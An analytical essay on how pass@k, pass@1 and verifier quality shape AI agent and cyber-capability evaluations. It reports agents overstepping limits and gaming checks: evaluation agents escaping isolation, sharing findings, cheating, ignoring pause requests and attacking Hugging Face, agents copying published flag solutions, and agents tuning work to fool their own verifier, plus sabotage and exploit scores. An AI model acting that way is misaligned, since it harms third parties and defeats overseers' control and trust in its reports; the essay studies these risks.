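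Selection improved less consistently. Dahal and colleagues first tested whether the agents could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. They asked each worker to rate its confidence in its answer, and had the controller, the part of the agent that assigns the work, record a verdict. They then measured how often a correct candidate was rated higher than an incorrect one. Guessing would achieve 50%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on the proofs, the rate was 55% using the workers' confidence and 88% using the controller's verdict. The gap was smaller for the other two models.

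Even 88% is less impressive than it sounds if there are many candidates. If one correct candidate is ranked against nine wrong ones whose ratings are independent of each other, the correct one could come first as little as 32% of the time (0.88⁹).

Dahal and colleagues separately tested how well the agents chose their final answer. On the grid puzzles and long reasoning problems, the agents usually submitted a candidate from the end of their longest chain of work, and about three-quarters of those runs had several such candidates. The test compared the agent's choice with a random pick from this group, counting only runs that contained a correct answer. With GPT-5.5 on the grid puzzles, the Meta-Reasoning Agent beat the random pick by 11 percentage points and the Direct Control Agent beat it by 3. On the long reasoning problems, the two agents had about the same margin with Opus 4.8, and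 the Direct Control Agent had a slightly larger one with Gemini 3.1 Pro. These margins can understate the agents' skill, since a random pick also does well when most of the candidates are correct.

An agent that keeps working can lose a correct answer. On the chess problems in LongCoT-mini, the Meta-Reasoning Agent did worse than direct control. A preliminary look at the transcripts suggested that further checking had led the agent to drop answers that were already right.

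An agent also may not use all of its budget. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, the Direct Control Agent used only about 18% of its 1,200 calls, and its score stayed near 64% as the allowance grew from 400 to 1,200. The Meta-Reasoning Agent rose from 64.1% to 71.5% over the same range. But with Opus 4.8 and only 400 calls, it scored 56.6%, compared with 62.7% for direct control, probably because its planning stages left fewer calls for the work. An agent's ability to benefit from extra tries therefore depends partly on the software around the model. Measuring pass@1 with one agent design may underestimate what the same model can do in another.

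### The limit set by an imperfect verifier

Suppose an agent produces candidates one at a time and submits the first one its verifier accepts. Each candidate is correct with probability p. The verifier accepts a correct candidate with probability t and an incorrect one with probability f.

A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability pt. It is both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. If the verifier rejects it, the agent starts again with the same chances as before. So the probability that the first accepted candidate is correct is the share of acceptances that are correct:

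$$Q=\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

The number of candidates doesn't appear in this formula. More tries make it more likely that the agent will submit something, but they don't make the submission any more likely to be right. If the agent may produce at most k candidates, and submits nothing when the verifier rejects them all, its chance of submitting a correct answer is:

$$Q\left[1-(1-A)^k\right],\qquad A=pt+(1-p)f$$

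Here A is the probability that the verifier accepts a given candidate. The table uses p = 5%. The perfect verifier makes no errors, and the others accept 90% of correct candidates.

| Candidates allowed | Correct, perfect verifier (pass@k) | Correct, f = 1% | Correct, f = 10% | Wrong answer submitted, f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 35% | 25% | 53% |
| 100 | 99% | 82% | 32% | 68% |
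| No limit | 100% | 83% | 32% | 68% |

If the verifier passes one wrong answer in ten, the agent's chance of submitting a correct answer stays at or below 32%, however many times it tries. Wrong candidates outnumber correct ones by 19 to 1, so even after this filtering, most of the answers that pass are wrong. If a wrong submission does damage, the chance of making one, shown in the last column, matters too. With this verifier, going from 10 candidates to 100 raises the chance of a correct submission by 7 percentage points and the chance of a wrong one by 15.

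The formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

$$\frac{Q}{1-Q}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{t}{f}$$

At p = 5%, the odds that a candidate is correct are 1 to 19. For an accepted candidate to have at least an even chance of being correct, the agent's verifier must be at least 19 times as likely to accept a correct candidate as a wrong one. At p = 1%, it must be at least 99 times as likely. The tasks that need the most attempts therefore also need the best verifier. If p is 0.5%, pass@1000 is over 99%, but an agent whose verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 1% of wrong ones will be right only 31% of the time.

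A second check helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Requiring two independent checks, each with t = 90% and f = 10%, raises the limit from 32% to 81%. Repeating the same check doesn't help if it makes the same mistakes each time. The formula also assumes that the verifier only accepts or rejects, and that it is equally likely to accept any wrong candidate. In practice, the verifier may accept one kind of mistake every time, and an agent that compares all its candidates before choosing may do better than one that takes the first accepted candidate.

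### How well agents check work in practice

One way to measure selection is to check how often a verifier picks a successful run from a fixed set of completed runs. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this method with five recorded runs for each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. All five runs had passed on 50 tasks and none had passed on three, so the choice of run mattered only for the remaining 36.

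They compared two ways of choosing among runs. In an earlier method, a model reads the record of each run and scores the run. In their own method, one model works out the task's requirements from the instructions alone, without seeing the agent's account of what it did. Other models then devise checks, run them in a saved copy of the environment as the run left it, and review the evidence. An ordinary program turns the results into a verdict, and a check that crashes never counts in the run's favour.

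| Method of choosing | Tasks credited, out of 89 | Tasks credited where the choice mattered, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and scoring, GPT-5.6 Luna | 74 | 24 |
| Reading and scoring, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 78 | about 28 |
| Running checks, GPT-5.6 Luna | 80 | 30 |
| Perfect choice (pass@5) | 86 | 36 |

The DeepSeek row is the closest to an agent judging its own work, because the same model had produced the runs. Its score is about 88%, compared with a pass@5 of 97%. That isn't a large loss, but most of these tasks were easy for the agent. On the 36 tasks where the choice of run affected the result, reading and scoring failed on between a fifth and a third. Running checks failed on a sixth, and the true failure rate may be higher, since Sun and colleagues credited a task whenever a successful run was among those tied for first place.

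Their method's six failures include both kinds of error that appear in the formula. On two tasks, the method accepted a failed run after checking it against files the agent had left behind. On two more, it rejected the only successful run because it read a requirement too literally. On the last two, it couldn't carry out the decisive check, in one case because the check needed an image model that wouldn't run in the test environment.

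Sun and colleagues also attached the verifier to a working agent so that it could correct itself before finishing. With the verifier, the agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, up from 63, and 11 of 12 public problems from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, up from 8. The agent took about ten times as long with the verifier, and they ran each task only once with it and once without. On six of the Terminal-Bench tasks, the agent passed without the verifier and failed with it.

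Results are weaker for office work. In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on the 600 tasks of AutomationBench, which involve jobs such as updating customer records and sending messages. The agent, built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, passed 22.3% of tasks with one attempt. When it made six attempts and a second copy of the model chose among them, it passed 31.2%. The second copy could use tools to inspect the results but had no access to the benchmark's scores.

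Lin and colleagues then improved this second copy's instructions and checking procedures and had it choose again from the same six attempts. The pass rate rose by another 4.6 points, so the earlier version must have missed some successful attempts.

An agent that can consult its verifier as it works may also learn which bad answers the verifier accepts. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, tested this with an agent that designs statistical models and explains its choices. The verifier checks each explanation by reversing the choice. For example, if the agent says an input is important, the verifier removes that input, retrains the model and measures whether accuracy drops. When the agent could run these tests before committing itself, more of its stated reasons passed, but the reasons held up less well on data it hadn't seen.

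This result concerns the agent's explanations rather than its success at the task, and the evidence is thin. Lee and colleagues used one model, six tasks and three repetitions, and they say their way of scoring small designs may account for part of the decline. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that f stays fixed. An agent that revises its work until the verifier accepts it is searching for anything the verifier will accept, including work the verifier should reject.

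### When the environment announces success

In some tasks, an agent needs no judgement to tell whether an attempt worked, because a program accepts the flag, a command runs on the target machine, or a password opens an account. In the formula, t is then close to 100% and f is close to zero, so the agent's chance of success is close to its coverage. Heelan's exploits are an example, since an agent can listen for the network connection as well as a person can.

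An unsupervised agent that can safely repeat a task, and can reliably tell from the environment whether each attempt worked, has a chance of success close to pass@k. A person who can't tell which attempts worked may do no better than pass@1. So the claim that pass@k applies to people and pass@1 to autonomous agents does not hold in general.

But the agent may not learn everything it needs to know from the environment. If a command runs on a victim's machine, the agent can tell that it got in, but not whether it set off an alarm. The signal can also be wrong, as Sun and colleagues found with a Terminal-Bench task that required a fast routine to calculate a property of small matrices (grids of numbers) to within a stated accuracy. The benchmark's test used the same random matrix of each size every time, and its speed test didn't check the answers. One agent's routine passed, but the verifier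 tried 4,083 inputs and found a matrix with very large and very small entries on which the routine failed.

An agent can tell most reliably whether an attempt has succeeded when the goal is a single event, such as opening a locked file. Its judgment is less reliable when the result has to hold in cases that nobody has tried, as with a program that must work on every input or an intrusion that must stay hidden for months.

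### Learning from failed attempts

When an agent remembers its failures, its chance of success can change from one attempt to the next. Let p₁ be the chance that its first attempt succeeds, p₂ the chance that the second succeeds after the first has failed, and so on. Its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

$$1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_k)$$

If every attempt has a 5% chance of success, an agent that makes ten attempts has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. If the agent learns enough from each failure to add two percentage points to its chance on the next attempt, the overall chance rises to 78%. If it draws the wrong lesson from its first failure, and its chance drops to 1% on every later attempt, the overall chance is only 13%.

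Lin and colleagues gave a learning agent six attempts, as many as their plain best-of-six, in three rounds of two. After each of the first two rounds, the model could revise the instructions for the agent doing the work, for the checker, or for both. In one task, early attempts left customer records unchanged because the agent believed a service was unavailable, and they also broke a rule about replies. The revised instructions covered that rule, and the next attempt followed it and completed the updates.

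The learning agent passed 37.0% of tasks, against 31.2% for plain best-of-six, but it used extra compute for checking and revising, so the comparison isn't at equal compute. A version of the agent that had access to the benchmark's scores while it worked passed 42.6%. That version also used a different self-improvement method, so the 5.6-point gap is only a rough estimate of what reliable feedback would add.

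Some of the lessons were wrong. Of the changes to the working agent's instructions that the system kept and that had a measurable effect, about 78% improved the result and the rest made it worse. In another task, the checker wrongly treated a file's timestamp as a business date and chose a failed result. Even learning from perfect feedback doesn't always help much. In the capture-the-flag experiment by Wei and colleagues, an agent that read its latest failure did only slightly better than one that started again.

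Lin and colleagues' method also needs tasks that the agent can repeat in isolation. They list irreversible actions and environments that can't be reset as limits on its use. For example, an agent that makes six attempts at sending an invoice to a real customer may send six invoices.

### Agents that share what they find

Agents can also learn from one another's attempts. OpenAI meant to isolate most of the agents in its cybersecurity evaluations, but the isolation failed in the events that led to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, an AI evaluation organisation, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about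 five days, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack.

According to METR, sharing let the agents reach milestones that none could have reached alone. Some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk so that the others could learn from the results. Such an experiment lowers the agent's own chance of success and raises the others', an effect that no calculation based on separate attempts can represent.

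A made-up example shows roughly how large the effect could be. Suppose a task requires two independent discoveries, and each agent has a 10% chance of making each one. An isolated agent succeeds 1% of the time, and ten isolated agents have a 9.6% chance of at least one success. If the ten pool their discoveries, they need only one agent to make each, so their chance rises to (1 − 0.9¹⁰)², or about 42%. This assumes that the agents recognise useful discoveries, and real agents did not always coordinate well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents getting in the way of each other's work and ignoring requests to pause.

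The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had a task that was impossible as set. If p is zero, pass@k is zero for every k. That score doesn't measure what a persistent agent will do when every permitted route fails, though an evaluator might find it reassuring.

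The agents in the incident also failed at selection in an unusual way. OpenAI reports that most of them already had the correct flag, which they had obtained by cheating. They believed that the scorer would also check how they had got it, so they kept looking for a way around that check. The scorer made no such check and would have accepted their answers, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

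Here the agents' mistaken doubts about their results were one reason they went on attacking, so an agent that can't recognise its own success isn't necessarily less dangerous. A low selection rate makes an agent less likely to complete its task, but it can also lead the agent to try more things along the way.

The figures warrant some caution because METR's investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and a small part of the activity was missing from their data. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they would have noted in it any removal that was important to their conclusions.

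### Two readings of a sabotage score

A single test can produce one score for an agent that acts alone and another for someone who can pick the best result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. When Apollo tested the ability to carry out sabotage in a simple simulated setting, GPT-5.4 had a mean score of 0.56 and a best-of-ten score of 0.74.

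The mean is more relevant to an agent that sabotages a system from inside. Suppose a company lets the model change its software without review, and the model inserts a fault. Once the change takes effect, the agent can't replace it with the best of ten versions. The higher figure fits a person who has the model draft ten acts of sabotage, tests them on a copy of the system and uses the one that works best. An agent with a private copy of the system could do the same if it could tell which version was best.

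A model that runs in many places at once is harder to classify. If ten copies each attempt sabotage, the most successful one may do the damage without anybody having to select it, which is a reason to use the best-of-ten figure. But all ten attempts leave traces. If each has a 10% chance of being noticed, independently of the others, there is a 65% chance that somebody notices at least one.

The card doesn't present the scores as success rates, so the best-of-ten score isn't a pass@10. If they were success rates and every task were equally hard, a rate of 56% would give a pass@10 of more than 99.9%. The actual rise was much smaller. If the maximum score is 1, even the best of ten runs must have fallen short of it on some tasks.

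The choice of figure also affects comparisons between models. The card gives GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model, a sabotage score of 0.88 but does not specify whether this is a mean or a best-of-ten. GPT-5.4 trails it by 0.32 if the score is a mean and by 0.14 if it is a best-of-ten.

OpenAI adds that the tests don't directly measure whether the model can reliably hide its sabotage, evade detection or succeed under realistic monitoring. An agent working inside a monitored company faces these problems from its first action, while a person with a private copy of the system can put them off until the fault is ready. So 0.56 shouldn't be read as the agent's chance of sabotaging the system without being caught.

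## What do cyber evaluations report, and what threat does each figure fit?

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which contains the sabotage scores, also reports three tests of hacking ability, each with a different scoring rule. Each test represents one of three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that did severe harm and concluded that every one of them required all three skills.

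| Test | Skill | Attempts | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Finding and using exploits | 16 per challenge | pass@12 |
| CVE-Bench, 34 flaws in web applications | Consistency | 3 per flaw | pass@1 |
| Cyber range, 15 simulated networks | Automating a whole attack | 16 per network | Pass if any attempt succeeds |

The choice of rule greatly affects the score. A model that succeeded on 10% of attempts at every task would score about 72% under the first rule, 10% under the second and 81% under the third.

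### Three rules in one card

In the capture-the-flag challenges, the model gets a Linux machine with common hacking tools and has to chain at least two steps of exploitation to recover the flag. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", which leaves the scoring rule unclear. Under the standard estimator, one success in 16 attempts gives a score of 75%. If "best set" means the best 12 of the 16 attempts, one success gives 100%, and the figure is pass@16. For a challenge that the model solves on 5% of attempts, the expected score is 46% under the standard estimator and 56% if the best 12 are counted. OpenAI may also have run several sets of 16 under different settings and reported the best one, which would raise the score by an unknown amount.

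On any of these readings, the score fits an attacker who works offline on a copy of the target, but it leaves out most of what a real attack involves beyond the exploit. OpenAI notes that these challenges test isolated skills along pre-scripted paths. They don't measure whether a model can run a campaign that uses deceptive messages and disguises against an opponent who adapts.

CVE-Bench is closer to an attack on a live target. The model gets a general description of its task, can't see the web application's source code, and has to probe the application from outside. OpenAI's experts consider the flaws fairly straightforward, so OpenAI wanted to know how consistently the model finds them. It says consistency matters because it affects what each discovery costs and could help an attacker evade defences that look for large numbers of attempts.

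These are good reasons to prefer pass@1 to pass@12, but pass@1 doesn't measure consistency directly. A score of 67% could come from a model that always solves two-thirds of the flaws, or from one that solves every flaw two times in three. Pass^3, the chance of solving a randomly chosen flaw three times in a row, would be 67% for the first model and 30% for the second.

Pass@1 also counts a whole run as one attempt, however many requests the agent sends. An agent that breaks into a website after 5,000 suspicious requests has succeeded on its first attempt, but a defender can see each request, and the agent may already have set off an alarm. The score therefore fits an attacker who gets one run at an unmonitored web application. It also covers only web applications, whose flaws OpenAI considers less broadly important than those in operating systems.

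In the cyber range, the model has to plan an attack on a simulated network and link several exploits to reach a goal. GPT-5.4 passed 11 of the 15 scenarios, or 73%. A pass may mean one success in 16 attempts or 16 in 16, and the published result doesn't show which.

This makes small differences between models hard to interpret. OpenAI calls GPT-5.4 a step down from GPT-5.3-Codex, which passed 12 scenarios. The two models' results differ on only one scenario, changing a network's firewall policy. If both models had a 5% chance of success per attempt on that scenario, one would pass and the other fail about half the time. An older model, GPT-5.2-Codex, passed a scenario that both newer models failed, which also suggests that luck affects the results.

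Missing results also complicate the comparison. GPT-5.2 Thinking has no result for four of the 15 scenarios, and these seem to count as failures, because its published pass rate of 47% equals seven passes out of 15. Among the 11 scenarios with a result, its pass rate was 64%.

The range score best fits an attacker who can try 16 similar networks and needs to compromise only one. The range has no defenders to interrupt the attack and less clutter than a real network, so the right path is easier to find. One scenario does penalise mistakes, by temporarily locking out an agent that triggers too many defences at once. All three models with a result on that scenario failed every attempt.

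OpenAI used these tests to decide whether it could rule out a "High" level of cyber capability, and concluded that it couldn't. A generous scoring rule suits that purpose because failing all 16 attempts is stronger evidence of inability than failing one. Even so, a model with a true success rate of 17% per attempt would fail all 16 about one time in 20.

### How often a model repeats a success

The GPT-5.4 card also includes results from Irregular, which tested the model on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attacks that require planning and recovery from setbacks. GPT-5.4 had an average success rate of 11% and solved 5 of the 11 challenges at least once. If each challenge had equal weight, the model succeeded on those five about 24% of the time (11% × 11/5), since the other six added nothing to the average.

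The model never succeeded on six challenges and succeeded about one time in four on the other five. Read alone, the 11% average could be misread as a small chance on every challenge, and the count of five as mastery of the challenges it solved. An autonomous agent that gets one try at a randomly chosen challenge has an 11% chance of success. A person who can keep retrying one of the five solved challenges could expect to need about four tries if that challenge has the average success rate for the five.

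Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for two later OpenAI models, and the same calculation shows how each one improved.

| Model | Average success rate | Solved at least once | Average rate on solved challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11% | 5 of 11 | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 6 of 10 | 45% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 9 of 10 | 66% |

From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of challenges solved rose from 45% to 60%, while the success rate on solved challenges nearly doubled. The solved count alone therefore leaves out most of the improvement. From Sol to Astra, both figures rose by roughly half. The first comparison is approximate because the benchmark shrank from 11 challenges to 10.

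The higher success rate matters most against a guarded target. If half of all failures end the campaign, an attacker who succeeds on 24% of attempts eventually wins 39% of campaigns, compared with 79% for one who succeeds on 66%.

Whether a challenge counts as "solved at least once" also depends on the number of runs, which neither OpenAI nor Irregular reports for this benchmark. Ten more runs per challenge might have added a sixth success for GPT-5.4 without any change in the model.

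### Scores near 100%

By April 2026, some tests had become too easy for the strongest models even with one attempt. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a pass@1 of 100% on 35 challenges from Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. The model solved each challenge in all ten of its attempts, while the three earlier Claude models in the comparison had 30 attempts at each. When a model never fails, pass@1, pass@k and pass^k are all 100%. Even an agent with one try and nobody to check its work would do well on such tasks. But Cybench contains separate puzzles with no defenders, and Anthropic says the benchmark no longer reveals enough about what frontier models can do.

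Anthropic ran each of the 1,507 tasks in CyberGym, a larger benchmark, only once. Each task asked the model to reproduce a known flaw in open-source software from a short description. Mythos Preview scored 0.83, up from 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6. With so many tasks, one attempt at each gives a precise average but doesn't show which tasks the model solves reliably. The score fits the threat from someone who reads a public notice about a flaw and wants a working demonstration of it, though a demonstration isn't yet a usable attack.

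Anthropic's work on Firefox shows how low pass@1 can be when a threat first appears. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for known Firefox flaws twice in several hundred attempts. If it made 400 attempts, its pass@1 was 0.5%, and someone working offline would need about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one working exploit.

Anthropic then turned this work into a formal test. It sorted crashes in Firefox 147 into 50 categories and ran five attempts from each, 250 in total. Mythos Preview did far better than the earlier models. Almost every successful run used the same two flaws, whichever category it had started from. The attempts are therefore more like 250 tries at one task than five tries at each of 50 tasks, and a high average doesn't mean the model can exploit 50 different flaws.

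When Anthropic removed crashes from those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the others, and it used four distinct flaws across the two versions of the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet had recognised the two best flaws but couldn't turn them into exploits, and that removing them led it to explore others. If so, its low score partly reflected a poor choice of which flaws to work on.

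The test gave half credit for a controlled crash, so an average score of 0.5 could mean that every run reached only a controlled crash or that half the runs succeeded completely and the rest failed. It also left out the browser's process sandbox, which confines an attacker who has taken over one part of the program. An attacker would need another exploit to escape it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar change. OpenAI retired its capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench because newer models had saturated them, and adopted harder benchmarks. One is ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model can demonstrate up to 16 capabilities for each flaw, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code.

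OpenAI gave the model five attempts at each flaw. If any attempt ran arbitrary code, the flaw received full credit. Otherwise, the score was the number of different capabilities shown across all five attempts, divided by 16. This is more generous than scoring only the best attempt. If one attempt showed eight capabilities and another showed four different ones, the flaw would score 12 out of 16, although neither attempt showed more than eight. The rule fits a skilled person who can combine the useful parts of several failed attempts, but not an agent that has to succeed in one run.

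Astra scored 100%, so at least one of its five attempts at each flaw must have run arbitrary code. Its pass@1 could still be much lower. A model that succeeded on 56% of its attempts at each flaw would have an even chance of scoring 100%.

OpenAI also thinks that exposure to old flaws during training may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to build an exploit for the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that instead. OpenAI built a second version with flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 39.0% on this version and Sol scored 5.5%. Astra's drop from 100% doesn't show how much memory inflated the original score, because the newer flaws may also be harder.

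SRE-Bench results are easier to interpret because OpenAI published scores for one attempt and for four. Its 262 tasks require a model to work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. A task counts as solved only if the model meets all six objectives.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | Tasks unsolved after four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% | 82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 2 |

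If every task had been equally hard for Sol, its pass@4 would have been 96%. The actual score of 68.7% suggests it almost always solves some tasks and almost never solves others. If both scores come from the same four attempts, Sol succeeded about 81% of the time on the tasks it solved at least once, compared with 89% for Astra. Most of Astra's lead therefore comes from tasks Sol couldn't do, rather than greater reliability on tasks both can solve. The 262 tasks are versions of only 19 programs, so Sol's 82 failures may come from a few programs it couldn't handle.

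Pass@4 fits only a user who can tell which of four conflicting accounts of a program is right. This rarely matters with Astra because its pass@1 is so high, but a Sol user who couldn't tell would have a success rate closer to the model's pass@1 of 56% than to its pass@4 of 69%.

The ExploitBench and ExploitGym results in the announcement come from Astra without its production safeguards, while the public version refuses to write demonstration exploits. The results therefore show what Astra could do for someone who has unrestricted access or has found a way around the refusals. OpenAI's measure of resistance to such attempts suits an attacker who can keep trying, because the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attacks. Its success rate is one minus the attacker's pass@n. A model that resisted 99% of independent attacks would resist all of 100 only 37% of the time.

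### Does a recovered flag prove an exploit?

All these scores depend on what the verifier accepts. A flag shows that the agent obtained a secret, but not how. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks. They reconstructed each attempt step by step and looked for an attack on the target before the flag first appeared.

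Agents recovered 1,056 flags. The record contained an attack supporting 72.9% of them. For another 10.9%, the agent had worked out the flag by reasoning that human reviewers accepted. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. The unsupported share ranged from 8.6% on one benchmark to 31.0% on Cybench.

Most of the unsupported flags (151) could be read without an attack. In 17 cases, the agent remembered the answer or looked it up. In one Cybench task, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target at all. It found the organisers' public solution online and submitted the flag given there. An ordinary scoring program would count this as a successful hack.

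Requiring evidence of an attack lowered each model's score by 17.4 to 22.6 points and changed the models' ranking. This standard is strict because it also excludes the valid derivations. Two AI models labelled the runs. Security researchers rechecked 92 cases and agreed with 93.5% of the labels for real exploits and 86.7% of the labels for flags obtained without one. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that on very easy challenges even a person may not be able to tell an exploit from a shortcut.

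Pass@k makes shortcuts more important. Suppose a model cannot perform the intended attack but finds an exposed flag by chance in 10% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@12 is 72%.

The study shows that a Cybench score isn't a reliable measure of hacking skill until someone checks how the model got its flags. It doesn't show that Anthropic's 100% on Cybench is wrong, because it used different models and software, limited spending to $3 an attempt, and had some targets that agents couldn't reach. Across its six models, the median share of Cybench runs that recovered a flag was only 36%.

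In ExploitGym, a benchmark of known flaws in widely used software, the model has to retrieve a flag from a remote machine, and an AI judge then decides whether it used the intended flaw. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview captured 226 flags on the benchmark's 898 tasks, but only 157 through the intended flaw. Opus 4.6 captured 36 flags, 15 of them through the intended flaw.

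An attacker who wants to get into a machine doesn't care which flaw works, so 226 better reflects the danger for targets like these. The count of 157 is better for an evaluator who wants to know whether the model could exploit a particular flaw elsewhere, because the easier route may not exist on another machine. A shortcut can still reflect a useful skill, since a real system may also leave a password exposed. But copying a solution from the organisers' website wouldn't work against a company that has no published solution.

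### Writing an exploit and using it

An exploit's success rate is separate from that of the model that writes it. A model may need 100 attempts to write an exploit that works every time, or only one attempt to write an exploit that fails nine times in ten by crashing the target. Cheng and colleagues point out that an attacker may have only one chance to use an exploit, which makes stability valuable.

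ExploitBench tests this to some extent. Its checking program runs the more advanced exploits several times with the computer's memory arranged differently, so an exploit that relies on a fixed address fails. Mythos Preview produced a nearly deterministic exploit for the flaw CVE-2023-6702, while the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. Astra failed to exploit the same flaw in OpenAI's test and switched to another. OpenAI's pooled score can't show this difference, because running arbitrary code through either flaw earns full credit.

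Cheng and colleagues ran their evaluation in two variants, one of which included prompts to keep working, and gave each model three attempts at every flaw in each variant. Across both variants, Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code through 21 of the 41 flaws, while no other model in their comparison did so through any. The difference between 21 and Astra's 41 doesn't cleanly measure progress, since the number of attempts and the surrounding software differed.

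The best of several attempts fits an attacker unusually well when the target is a smart contract, a program that holds and transfers digital money on a blockchain. In Anthropic's SCONE-bench, a model tries to steal a contract's funds in a local simulation. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 contracts with recently reported exploits and took the best of eight attempts at each. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took about $35 million in simulated funds, $15 million more than the next-best model.

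A thief could do much the same in practice by running eight attempts on a private copy of the contract and using only the most profitable one. The simulation serves as the verifier and also shows how much money each attempt takes. The figure still depends on the real contract behaving like the copy when the thief strikes, and on nobody intervening.

OpenAI's expert-led tests of Astra come closest to a single autonomous attack. The experts gave the model a goal, source code and standard tools, and supervised it only to ensure safety and validate results. After 29 hours it had produced a working exploit for a widely used browser. The experts found that this version lacked some production protections, so they asked the model to adapt its exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra exploited a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

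Each of these tests counts as one attempt but includes a lot of retrying. Astra could use up to 64 subagents, copies that work on parts of a problem, to pursue many ideas at once. OpenAI reports no success rate for these tests, so they show that Astra can do such work but not how often it would succeed. The results fit a well-funded attacker who can work offline for days. In the browser test, the experts also told the model that its first success wasn't good enough, a correction that an unsupervised agent wouldn't have received.

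Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on FrontierCyber, a benchmark of real software and devices, but none of the seven in the hardest group. One of its browser exploits worked with the browser's content sandbox switched off. The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because the targets differed and the amount of computing may have too. Together they show that one success on a hardened product doesn't mean the model can break into hardened systems in general.

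### Networks with nobody defending them

AISI reports average success rates and counts of completed attacks, which are easier to interpret than a pass on at least one of 16 attempts. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, averaged over five runs per task. The model also completed "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. AISI estimates that the full attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

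These are single-attempt rates, but the attempts were long. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens for each expert task and 100 million for the network, and results on the network were still improving at that limit. A higher limit would raise pass@1 without any change to the model, much as more attempts raise pass@k.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) adds results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

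| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |

The Decoder reported AISI's earlier result for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones as 2 of 10, but AISI's later post gives 3 of 10 without explaining the change. The difference hardly matters, since two and three are the most likely scores for a model with a true success rate of 25%. Mythos Preview's rise from three to six could also be partly luck, since two equally good versions would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The newer version's completions of Cooling Tower, which simulates a network that controls industrial equipment, are further evidence that it was better.

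Under OpenAI's rule for its cyber range, every model in the table would pass The Last Ones. The counts are more useful for predicting harm from someone who attacks many poorly defended companies, because pass@1 multiplied by the number of targets gives the expected number of victims. If real networks were as easy as the simulation, an attacker who already had access to 100 of them could expect about 60 complete takeovers with the newer version of Mythos Preview and about 30 with GPT-5.5. Pass@100, the chance of at least one takeover, would be almost 100% for both.

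AISI also estimates the length of the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. This measure requires reliability, so it suits an agent left to work alone. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, and Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in every run. AISI can no longer tell at what task length the models' reliability would begin to fall, because its longest task takes an expert only 12 hours.

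None of these results covers an attack against active defenders. In AISI's simulated networks, the model starts with access already gained, nobody tries to stop it, and it isn't penalized for actions that would trigger an alert. In a long attack, small risks of detection would add up. Suppose each of the 32 steps had a 2% chance of alerting a defender who then ended the attack. Even an agent that made no other mistakes would finish only 52% of the time, and a success rate of 60% would fall to about 31%. With a 5% chance per step, the 60% would fall to about 12%. These risks are hypothetical, and a real agent takes many more actions than there are steps.

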